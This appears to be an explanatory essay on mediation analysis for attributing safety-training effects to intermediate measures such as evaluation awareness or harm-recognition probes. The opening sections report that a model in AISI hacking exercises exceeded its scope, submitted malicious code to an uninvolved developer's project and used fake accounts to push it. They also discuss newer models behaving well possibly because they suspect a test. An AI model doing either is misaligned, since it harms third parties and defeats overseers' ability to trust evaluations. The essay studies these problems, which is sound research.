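# Natural indirect effects in safety training: estimating how much of a behaviour change runs through an intermediate measure

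## What it means to attribute a training effect to an intermediate measure

Mediation analysis is the branch of causal inference that splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed it for questions such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure. AI developers now face similar questions about safety training, which is further training that aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests or keep within its instructions. Safety training changes many things inside the model at once. Developers can measure a few of these changes and want to know how much of the improvement in behaviour came through a change they measured.

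One such question has been open since October 2026. In July of that year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running hacking exercises with live internet access on Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the software project of a real, uninvolved developer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

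AISI's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and with outsiders the model was not supposed to attack, and tested eight recent models on them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rates for newer Claude models were 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and zero (Opus 5.5).

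As attacks fell, the models' reasoning also began to mention the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves well, more often. This happened in only 2% of runs with Mythos 5, but much more often with the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic, however, suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

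How much of the 60-point fall ran through the belief that the exercise was a test depends on what Opus 5.5 would do if it kept every other effect of its training but suspected a test as rarely as Mythos 5 does. If it still attacked almost nobody, the improvement should carry over to deployment, where most work is not a test and a model has little reason to think otherwise. If its attack rate rose back to 50%, five sixths of the fall came from suspicion, and a score of zero on the exercise would be almost useless for predicting its behaviour on a customer's network. The published attack rates are compatible with either result.

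### Checkpoints, outcomes and three kinds of measure

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The cleanest way to study a training change is to compare the checkpoints just before and just after it. A=0 denotes the model without the change, and A=1 the model with it. Developers of open models sometimes publish the whole series of checkpoints. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used three checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: one after training on example answers, one after training on preferences between answers, and one after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The model mentioned being tested about equally often at the first two checkpoints and substantially more often after the reinforcement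 learning.

AISI's comparison is much rougher than that, because Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 are separate products and outsiders do not know everything that differs between them. Labelling them A=0 and A=1 treats all their differences as a single "training change", so we cannot yet attribute even the 60-point fall to *safety* training.

The behaviour outcome, Y, is the conduct that the training was meant to change. Here it is whether a run ends with an attempt to deliver a payload; in other studies it is whether the model refuses a harmful request. The intermediate measure, M, is harder to define because nobody observes a model's "belief that this is a test" directly, so researchers use roughly three kinds of stand-in.

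A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it runs. Feng and colleagues built one for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, by supplying "testing" and "deployment" answers to 280 prompts and using the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. On 120 new prompts, it separated the two kinds of text with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe is therefore a useful but far from exact measure of what the model represents internally.

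A judge model is a language model that labels or scores another model's transcripts. Anthropic uses one in its audits, in addition to a review by an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing how common awareness is but almost nothing about how it affects behaviour. Using this score as M is also a problem because a transcript reaches 6 only if the awareness appears to have shaped something the model did, so the score already includes a judgement about the effect. Testing whether awareness changes behaviour requires a measure that can also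 be high when awareness changes nothing.

Written reasoning is the text that many models produce before they act or answer. It is the easiest of these measures to collect and also the easiest to over-read. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs while working, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The same model is nearly oblivious on one measure and fairly aware on the other. (The categories also overlap in practice, since it usually takes a judge model to sort thousands of pages of reasoning.)

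"It thinks it is being tested" can describe different beliefs with different effects on behaviour. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may conclude that nobody can get hurt and attack more freely, while one that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to hold back. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar split in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning framed a request as a test of its ability than when it framed the request as a test of its boundaries. When they inserted sentences with these framings at the start of the reasoning, 10 of 11 shifted compliance in the predicted direction. A score that counts both beliefs together could therefore double without any change in the part that matters for safety.

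### Potential outcomes

To say what "ran through" means, statisticians use potential outcomes. Y(1) stands for what happens on a given task if the trained checkpoint does it, and Y(0) for what happens if the untrained checkpoint does it. In medicine nobody gets to see both, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Language models are more obliging. Anyone who holds both checkpoints can run each of them on the same task a hundred times. The total effect of the training is the difference in averages,

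total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over tasks and runs. Getting it is mostly a matter of paying for the runs. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, with all the reservations above about treating them as a pair, it is 0% − 60%, or −60 points.

M has potential values too. M(0) is the measure under the untrained checkpoint and M(1) is the measure under the trained one, and both are just as easy to collect. Answering the deployment question requires Y(1, M(0)), the trained model's behaviour with its measure at the *untrained* value. We can't observe this combination by running the two checkpoints, because running the trained one gives M(1). The natural indirect effect compares the trained model's actual behaviour with this unobserved combination, and it is the usual definition of the part of the training effect that runs through M.

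### Two shortcuts that fail

A rise in awareness (M) and a fall in attacks (Y) after training are not enough to show that awareness explains all or much of the drop.

Suppose that before safety training, a model refuses 36% of harmful requests, and its reasoning mentions a possible test in 10% of runs. After training, it refuses 66% and mentions a test in 60% of runs. Let M be whether a run contains such a mention. The training may only have made mentions more common. If runs with a mention end in refusal 90% of the time and runs without one 30% of the time, both before and after training, the overall refusal rates are exactly 36% and 66%. In that case, all 30 percentage points of the gain run through M, and refusals would fall back to their old level if mentions did. But the training may instead have taught the model to refuse 66% of harmful requests whether or not its reasoning mentions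 a test, with the extra mentions a by-product of the model becoming more capable. Then none of the gain runs through M. Both accounts produce the same overall refusal and mention rates, so those rates alone can't distinguish them.

The by-product account is plausible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that mentions of testing rose sharply after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities, with no training against deception. In AISI's own data, the two quantities moved together in the wrong direction across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models reasoned increasingly often that the tool results were fake, reaching 89% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, while payload delivery rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. Doubting the tools might encourage attacks, but it seems at least as likely that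 a more capable model is better both at seeing through a simulation and at getting an attack to the final stage. Capability would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together without either affecting the other.

If an experiment lowers a model's awareness of being tested and its behaviour changes, the change may not have run through awareness, because the intervention can affect behaviour in other ways. Feng and colleagues held 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B at the average activity they show when the reasoning does not mention a test. Mentions of a test almost disappeared and refusals fell, but the written mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. Refusals also fell in runs that had contained no mention to begin with, and about half of the drop went through a component of the neurons' output that feeds refusal directly. These figures come from one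 open model and cover only the written text, so recognition that the model does not write down could account for more.

The other shortcut is to check whether M predicts Y within each checkpoint. In the invented example, if runs with a mention end in refusal 90% of the time and runs without one 30% of the time, then mentions are not irrelevant noise, but this may not show that they drive refusal.

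Refusal rates can look as if training worked entirely through the model's mentions of being tested, even when those mentions have no effect on refusal. Suppose 10% of requests are flagrantly harmful, 50% are moderately harmful and 40% look innocent. Before and after training, the model recognises the flagrant requests, mentions that each looks like a test and refuses 90% of them. It misses the innocent-looking ones at both checkpoints, refusing 30% and never mentioning a test. Training changes only its response to the moderately harmful requests. The untrained model treats them like innocent ones, while the trained model recognises the harm, mentions a test each time and refuses 90%. Overall, mentions rise from 10% to 60% and refusals from 36% to 66%. At each checkpoint, the refusal rate is 90% with a mention and 30% without. We would see the same figures if the added mentions caused the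 whole increase in refusals. In this example, however, recognising harm produces both the mention and the refusal, so the trained model would still refuse 66% of requests if the mentions were suppressed.

AISI's data barely allow this check. Opus 5.5 delivered no payload in any of its 300 runs, so delivery doesn't vary within that model and nothing can predict it. For Mythos 5, the researchers analysed full reasoning in 100 runs, and 2% of those is two runs. An analyst would have to pool models to find out whether aware runs end better than unaware ones, which brings every other difference between the models back into the comparison.

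The models' written reasons for holding back are more encouraging. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped short of an attack, their reasons were mostly that it was out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles. This difference is consistent with a real change in alignment, but also with models that suspect a test and write what a good model would write. Järviniemi and colleagues list their reliance on models' own accounts among the study's limitations.

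### From regression to counterfactuals

For several decades researchers answered questions like this with regression. Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out the standard recipe in 1986, in a paper on mediators and moderators in social psychology. It fits three equations:

- Y = constant + c·A + error
- M = constant + a·A + error
- Y = constant + c′·A + b·M + error

Here c is the total effect and c′ is what remains of it once M is in the equation. The indirect effect is the product a·b, which in linear models equals c − c′. In the invented example, the recipe gives a = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and b = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so a·b is 0.30, the entire effect, and c′ is zero. An analyst would report 100% mediation. That figure is right if mentions cause refusals but completely wrong if recognition of harm causes both, and the regression output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

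A popular way to estimate mediation is still to add the intermediate measure to a regression and see how much the estimated effect shrinks. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) applies a version of this method to groups of AI agents working under different forms of organisation. It first estimates each organisation's effect on a safety score, then adds measures of how much the team tested, discovered and fixed, and reports the percentage by which the effect shrinks as "% mediated". In one breakdown by model, the estimated benefit of giving the team a safety document grew from 0.535 to 0.572 when these measures were added, which gives a mediated share of −7%. A negative share is not necessarily an error, since an indirect path can work against the total effect, but it shows that the percentage is a ratio of regression coefficients and not a portion of a whole.

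A deeper problem with the regression approach was that it defined an indirect effect only through its own equations. Outside linear models, a·b and c − c′ generally disagree, and without an independent definition there was no way to say which was correct. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects by comparing what would happen under different combinations of treatment and intermediate value, including combinations that never occur together. They also showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate the two effects, because M and Y can still have common causes. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave the natural direct and indirect effects their present names and general form, along with conditions under which they can be estimated from data.

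Jesse Vig and colleagues brought this framework into language-model research in 2020, in a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and related models. The treatment was an edit to the prompt, such as replacing "nurse" with "man" in the opening of a sentence. The outcome was the relative probability the model gave to "he" and "she", and the intermediate variables were individual neurons and the attention heads that move information between words. The researchers could run the model on one prompt while setting a neuron to the value it took under the other, a combination that medical researchers have to infer.

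The framework is harder to apply to safety training. Vig and colleagues changed a word in the input and kept the network fixed, so they could compare the same neuron in both conditions. Training changes the network, and the neuron at a given position may have a different function afterwards. The intermediate variable is also usually a measurement of the model rather than a component of it. Overwriting a judge's recorded score, for example, doesn't affect whether the model attacks anyone.

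Two questions remain. The first is whether the natural indirect effect can serve as attribution for safety training at all, so that a developer who reads "40% of the improvement ran through evaluation awareness" learns something true about the training and can act on it. The second is what must hold when M is itself learned, as probes and judge models are. A thermometer works the same way before and after a patient takes a drug, but we can't assume that a classifier fitted to one checkpoint's activations works the same way on another's.

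## The natural indirect effect, defined and computed

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and wants to know how much of the gain came from the model recognising harm more often. Here M is a yes/no reading, say from a probe with a cut-off, that the model recognises a prompt as harmful, and Y is whether it refuses. The developer runs both checkpoints on the same large set of harmful prompts and gets these (hypothetical) results:

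| Checkpoint | Prompts with M=1 | Refusals when M=0 | Refusals when M=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (A=0) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After training (A=1) | 80% | 30% | 90% |

Before training, the model refuses 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29% of prompts overall. Afterwards it refuses 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 78%, so the total effect is 49 percentage points.

Training made the model recognise harm more often and also made it more likely to refuse once it did. The model used to refuse half of the prompts it recognised as harmful, and now it refuses nine in ten. An analyst has to credit that increase either to recognition or to the rest of the training, and more than one way of doing so is defensible.

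### Two observed averages and two calculated ones

Y(a, m) denotes whether checkpoint a would refuse a prompt if its reading were set to m. Without that intervention, the checkpoint has its own reading, M(a), so Y(1) = Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0) = Y(0, M(0)).

Statisticians call the average of the unobserved outcome Y(1, M(0)) a cross-world mean because, for each prompt, it pairs one checkpoint's behaviour with the other's readings.

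Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, gives the general recipe for calculating such averages. Take the trained model's refusal rate at each value of M and weight it by how often that value occurred before training:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | A=1, M=m] × P(M=m | A=0) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.48.

This works because the example has no confounding. The refusal rate among prompts with M=1 is the rate we would get by setting M to 1, and a prompt's old reading gives no further information about how the trained model would respond to it. If measured features of the prompts affect both M and Y, the analyst does the calculation separately for each kind of prompt and then averages the results.

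The opposite mixture, the untrained model with the trained model's recognition, refuses 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 44% of prompts. That completes a small grid of refusal rates:

| | Recognition as before training | Recognition as after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 29% | 44% |
| Model after training | 48% | 78% |

Every effect in this section except the controlled one is a difference between cells of the grid:

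- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.78 − 0.48 = 0.30. It changes recognition and keeps the trained model.
- The natural direct effect (NDE) is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.48 − 0.29 = 0.19. It changes the model and keeps the old recognition.
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.44 − 0.29 = 0.15. It changes recognition and keeps the untrained model.
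- The mediated interaction is NIE − PIE = 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15.

The NIE and NDE always sum to the total effect. The cross-world mean is added in the NDE and subtracted in the NIE, so it cancels and leaves E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Here the sum is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49. The argument doesn't require a linear model, so Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, can use the same split for outcomes and measures of any kind.

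The mediated interaction exists because training made recognition more effective at producing refusals. Recognition raises the refusal rate by 30 points in the untrained model (from 20% to 50%) and by 60 points in the trained one (from 30% to 90%). Multiplying the extra 30 points by the 50-point rise in recognition gives a mediated interaction of 0.15.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use diseases to illustrate two kinds of indirect effect. In mediated interaction, the intermediate damage is dangerous only while its cause is present. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but the damage regresses if the reflux stops. In pure mediation, the damage causes harm whether or not the exposure continues, as with infertility from radiation damage to the gonads. In the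 refusal example, the indirect effect is half mediated interaction and half pure mediation. Researchers have also measured mediated interactions inside transformers by setting internal states directly.

The Baron–Kenny regression cannot represent this difference because it fits a single coefficient to the effect of M. With equal numbers of runs from the two checkpoints, that coefficient is about 0.43, an average of 0.3 and 0.6 weighted according to how much M varies at each checkpoint. The product a·b is then 0.21, or 44% of the total effect, which matches neither the NIE nor the PIE.

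### Training held on or held off

The share mediated is 61% when the NIE is divided by the total effect and 31% when the PIE is used instead. Both figures come from the same data, with no confounding or sampling error, so they differ only because the NIE and PIE define the indirect effect differently.

Both quantities are called the "natural indirect effect". Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* defined it with the treatment held off, so Pearl's NIE is the PIE here, while Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser hold the treatment on. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the two the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. Anyone comparing the share mediated in two papers should check which definition each one uses.

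*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) argues that researchers should choose which effect to estimate based on what they want to learn. For a developer, that choice usually depends on which model will be running.

Suppose users learn to disguise harmful requests so that the trained model recognises them only as often as the old model did. If the disguise affects refusals only through recognition, the refusal rate falls from 78% to 48%. The developer loses 30 of the 49 points, and those 30 points are the NIE. The deployment question about evaluation awareness has the same form.

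Now suppose the developer wants to skip the training and improve recognition in the old model, perhaps by adjusting its activations. Refusals would rise from 29% to 44%. This 15-point gain is the PIE, so the relevant share is 31%.

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes the held-on version as the part of the response "owed to" mediation, meaning that mediation was necessary for it. He describes the held-off version as the part "explained by" mediation, meaning that mediation was sufficient for it. The two are equal whenever M has the same effect with and without the treatment.

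Pearl also objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE. In Pearl's view, this definition is redundant, and it describes a different transition from the direct effect, which makes the two paths awkward to compare. The objection seems right if the aim is to compare the paths on equal terms. The PIE and NDE both start from the untrained model's 29%, and the direct path is slightly stronger, at 19 points against 15. These add up to only 34 points, and the remaining 15 points of the total effect belong to neither path. A developer who already has the trained model and wants to know what could be lost has good reason to start from the trained model instead.

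The PIE can also be part of a decomposition that sums to the total effect. In *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, Chetty and Imai (2025) pair each indirect effect with the direct effect measured at the opposite setting. For the PIE, that is the direct effect with recognition at its trained level, 78% − 44% = 34 points, and 15 + 34 = 49. They also give an average of the two decompositions, which would attribute 22.5 points, or 46% of the total effect, to recognition. The average avoids choosing between the conventions, but neither model in the grid would gain or lose 22.5 points, and I can't think of a decision for which it would be the right number.

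### Fixing M at one value

The natural effects let M vary from prompt to prompt. A controlled direct effect (CDE) sets it to the same value everywhere:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to work by Robins in 1986. In the refusal example, training adds 10 points if the model never recognises harm (CDE(0) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10) and 40 points if it always does (CDE(1) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40). The NDE is the average of the two, weighted by how common recognition was before training, which gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19.

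Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* shows how much the two kinds of direct effect can differ. A hypothetical patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is positive.

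The CDE is the right quantity when someone can set M. If a developer plans to force recognition to "yes" on every prompt, CDE(1) is the effect that training would add. The CDE is less useful for attribution because no fixed value of M blocks the direct path, so there is no matching controlled indirect effect.

Subtracting CDE(0) from the total effect leaves 39 points, or 80%, and it is tempting to call this the part due to recognition. It is the part that would disappear if neither model ever recognised harm, but not all of it is mediated. The four-way decomposition that Ikram and VanderWeele use, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* also sets out, divides the 49 points as follows:

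| Component | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at M=0 | 0.3 − 0.2 | 10 |
| Reference interaction | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15 |

The reference interaction comes from the 30% of prompts that the model already recognised as harmful before training. On these, training adds 40 points instead of 10, because the model now acts on recognition that it used to ignore. This extra gain counts as a direct effect because training did not create the recognition. Nearly half of the 19-point direct effect therefore still depends on the model recognising harm.

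### Shares above 100% and below zero

The share mediated can be read as a proportion only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* describes a classic case of opposite signs, in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis.

Something similar could easily happen in safety training. Suppose recognition still rises from 30% to 80%, but the same training also makes the model more compliant overall, so that it refuses only 5% of prompts when M=0 and 40% when M=1. Overall refusals go from 29% to 33%. The cross-world mean is 15.5%, so the NIE is +17.5 points, the NDE is −13.5 points and the share mediated is 17.5/4, or 438%.

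If the trained model refused 30% of recognised prompts instead of 40%, overall refusals would fall to 25%. The NIE would still be +12.5 points, but the total effect would be −4 points and the share would be −313%. In both versions, better recognition prevented a large drop in refusals. The share changes from a large positive value to a large negative one because the total effect passes through zero.

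Sampling error makes this worse. With 200 separately sampled prompts per checkpoint, that 4-point total effect has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the sign of the share.

Chetty and Imai report an example from a study of Taiwanese families, which asked whether having a younger brother rather than a younger sister affects a first-born daughter's chance of university admission. A brother may take resources from her, but parents who have a son also tend to have fewer children, which leaves more for each. The estimated total effect was 0.20 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.13. The standard analysis put the indirect effect through family size at 0.22 points, or 110% of the total. A second analysis, which used twin births as a source of chance variation in family size, put it at 2.24 points against a total of 0.21, a share of more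 than 1,000%. Both analyses hold the treatment off when computing the indirect effect. Published work on AI safety has also produced shares above 100%.

It is safer to report the NIE and NDE in percentage points, with their uncertainty, and to add the share only if both have the same sign and the total is clearly different from zero.

Even a well-behaved share is easy to apply to the wrong thing. "61% of the improvement ran through recognition" does not mean that 61% of the trained model's refusals did. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2025), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, study the probability that one particular outcome came about through M. Take a prompt that the trained model recognised as harmful and refused. Under their assumptions, which include that neither the training nor the trained model's recognition ever works against refusal, the probability is

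(1 − 0.3/0.9) × (1 − 0.3/0.8) = 0.42.

The first factor is the chance that the refusal depended on recognition, and the second is the chance that the recognition was new. Their product is the same 30 points divided by 72% (the share of prompts that the trained model both recognises and refuses) instead of by the 49-point improvement.

### Carrying the effect, reproducing it and standing in for it

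In the example, training recognition alone would deliver less than a third of the improvement, even though recognition carried 61% of it, because most of the value of recognition depends on how the trained model responds to the harm it recognises. Giving the old model the trained model's recognition raises refusals from 29% to only 44%, compared with 78% for the trained model. Even if the old model recognised harm in every prompt, it would refuse only 50% of them.

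Pearl's *The Mediation Formula* has a medical example with the same structure. A drug raises the recovery rate by 46 percentage points and also stimulates an enzyme. About 30% of the effect depends on this stimulation, but stimulating the enzyme without the drug would produce only 7% of the effect. Pearl concludes that replacing the drug with another enzyme stimulant is unlikely to work.

In the extreme case, the share of the effect mediated by M is 100% with treatment held on and 0% with it held off. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, so the NDE is zero. The PIE is also zero because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug.

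The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful prompts if it has neither recognition nor the other effects of training, and 90% if it has either or both. Recognition never occurs before training and always occurs after it. Changing recognition alone would then produce the full 70-point gain, but the NIE is zero because the trained model would refuse just as often without recognition.

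Whether M is a good stand-in for Y is a separate question. Developers would like to track an easy-to-collect internal reading instead of running a full set of refusal tests, and in the running example the reading looks ideal for this. Recognition rises from 30% to 80% and refusals rise from 29% to 78%, so their averages are almost identical at both checkpoints.

The match between the reading and the refusal rate would not hold under a different kind of training. A round that improved only recognition would give a reading of 80% and a refusal rate of 44%. A round that improved everything except recognition would leave the reading at 30% while refusals rose to 48%. Either failure can occur even when the NIE is large. A measure can also be a good stand-in for refusals without carrying any of the effect, as with the test mentions that accompanied refusals. To trust the reading as a substitute,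 a developer would have to check that it keeps predicting refusals across several different training changes, and two checkpoints supply only one.

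## What no unmeasured confounding requires when training is the treatment

The 48% refusal rate in the refusal example combines the trained model's refusal rates with the old model's readings; nobody observed the trained model refusing at that rate. The figure is correct only because the example was constructed to have no confounding. A developer with real checkpoints has to argue that confounding is absent. The experimental design justifies part of this assumption, and the rest depends on what the prompts contain and what else the training changed.

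### Three assumptions and the formula they give

Let X be whatever the analyst has recorded about a prompt, such as its topic. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser begin by assuming consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity.

Consistency connects potential outcomes to data. Running checkpoint a gives M = M(a) and, if that reading is m, Y = Y(a, m). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a condition that connects two hypothetical quantities: Y(1, M(0)) must equal Y(1, m) whenever M(0) = m. The outcome must be the same whether a reading of m is the trained model's own or comes from the old model. This can fail when M is a summary, such as a probe reading that many activation patterns share. If those patterns lead to different refusal rates, "the refusal rate with the reading set to 0" has no single value.

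Sequential ignorability consists of two conditions that must hold for all values of a, a′ and m. Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

- Training is ignorable: {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X. Which checkpoint handles a prompt carries no information about how that prompt would turn out.
- The reading is ignorable: Y(a′, m) ⊥ M | A = a, X. Among prompts of the same kind at the same checkpoint, the reading carries no information about how either checkpoint would respond if its reading were set to m.

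Positivity requires every value of M to have some chance of occurring at both checkpoints for each kind of prompt. The cross-world mean requires slightly less. For each kind of prompt, any value of M that occurs in the old model must sometimes occur in the trained model too, because otherwise there is no trained-model refusal rate to use for that value.

The formula follows in four steps, taking prompts with X = x:

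1. Sort the prompts by their old reading. By consistency, E[Y(1, M(0)) | x] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, x] × P(M(0) = m | x).
2. Drop the condition on the old reading, so that E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, x] becomes E[Y(1, m) | x]. Ignorability of the reading, with a = 0 and a′ = 1, allows this for runs of the old checkpoint, and ignorability of training extends it to all prompts.
3. Replace the hypothetical refusal rate with an observed one. Both kinds of ignorability and consistency give E[Y(1, m) | x] = E[Y | A=1, M=m, x].
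4. Replace the hypothetical readings with observed ones. Ignorability of training and consistency give P(M(0) = m | x) = P(M=m | A=0, x).

Averaging over the kinds of prompt gives the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | A=1, M=m, X=x] × P(M=m | A=0, X=x) × P(X=x).

With no X to adjust for, this is the earlier calculation, 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.48.

### What the developer controls

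A clinical trial makes treatment ignorable by assigning it at random. A developer can do better by running both checkpoints on every prompt, so the total effect of 49 points needs no adjustment for differences between prompts.

However, nobody assigns the readings. The trained model recognises harm in 80% of prompts, and the 20% it misses are probably unusual. Suppose that it still recognises everything the old model did. Then 30% of prompts were recognised before training, 50% are newly recognised and 20% are still missed. The formula assumes that, without recognition, the trained model would refuse the newly recognised prompts at the same 30% rate as the missed ones. But if the missed prompts are the best disguised, the model might well refuse the newly recognised ones more often, even without recognition. If it refused 60% of them, the cross-world mean would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 +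 0.3 × 0.9 = 63%, and the NIE would be 15 points instead of 30.

Randomising M as well would solve this problem, but Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that an experimenter who randomises both variables can no longer see how the treatment affects M, which is half of any indirect effect. Developers can at least run the two experiments separately if they have a way to set M inside the model.

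Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, notes that when the treatment is randomised, an analyst can get the total effect right without adjusting for anything but may still get the split into direct and indirect effects wrong. So a set of prompt features that is good enough for comparing two checkpoints may be useless for explaining the difference between them.

### How large the error is in a linear model

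Let R be a prompt feature that the analyst leaves out, with variance s². Because both checkpoints run on the same prompts, R is unrelated to A. Suppose that

- M = αA + dR + noise, where the noise has variance v
- Y = θA + βM + lR + separate noise

and the analyst regresses Y on A and M. The coefficient on M then depends only on the part of M that A does not predict. This part is dR plus noise, and its variance is d²s² + v. Y varies with it for two reasons: M affects Y with weight β, and R, which makes up some of this part, affects Y with weight l. Their covariance is therefore β(d²s² + v) + l·d·s². Dividing by the variance gives

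coefficient on M = β + l·d·s² / (d²s² + v).

If M has no effect on Y and the other quantities all equal 1, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

This confounding can reverse a conclusion. Suppose training raises M by 2 and improves Y by 1, entirely through other routes. If confounding gives M a coefficient of 0.5 in the regression, the estimated indirect effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the estimated direct effect is zero. M then appears to account for the whole improvement, although it contributed nothing. The estimated total effect is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the error.

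Cao derives the same term as part of a more general result. When the treatment is not randomised, the omitted cause can also bias the estimated effect of A on M. Randomisation removes that bias but increases the bias in the M coefficient, because adjusting for A no longer removes any variation in R.

More data won't reduce the bias, because the formula does not depend on sample size. The bias can also hide a real effect. With β = 0.5 and l = −1, for example, the coefficient is zero. Less noise in M makes the bias larger. As v shrinks, the bias in the example grows from 0.5 towards 1, because a larger share of the variation in M comes from R. These results assume that the analyst measures M exactly, and measurement error adds its own bias. Sensitivity analysis uses formulas like this in reverse, to find how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result.

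### Confounders that are already in the prompt

A blunt request can produce a higher harm reading on a probe than a veiled one, and also make refusal more likely, even if the model does not use the reading.

Suppose half the prompts are blunt and half are veiled. The trained model refuses 90% of blunt prompts and 10% of veiled ones, regardless of the probe's reading, so it refuses 50% overall. The reading is positive on 90% of blunt prompts, up from 30% before training, and on 30% of veiled ones, up from 10%. An analyst who ignores bluntness finds that the trained model refuses 70% of prompts with a positive reading and 20% of the rest. The reading was positive on 20% of all prompts before training, so the formula gives a cross-world mean of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% and an NIE of 20 points. Calculating the cross-world mean separately for blunt and veiled prompts gives 90% and 10%, which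 average to 50%, so the NIE is zero, the correct value.

Task difficulty can produce the opposite pattern. In a hacking exercise, harder challenges may lead to fewer completed attacks and to longer reasoning, which leaves more room to mention a test. Mentions would then correlate with good behaviour even if they had no effect on it.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, studied topic as a confounder when identifying which layers of two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, were responsible for toxic text. Politics, for example, attracts more toxic language than other topics, so a layer that responds to politics can look like a source of toxicity. When they grouped prompts into three topics and adjusted for topic, responsibility was spread more evenly across the layers, especially in Bloomz. The treatment was the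 prompt rather than a training change, but the confounding is of the same kind. The adjustment was coarse, with toxicity rates differing by only about two percentage points between topics for Bloomz and one point for Phi-3-mini. The study also did not switch off the layers it identified to see whether toxicity fell.

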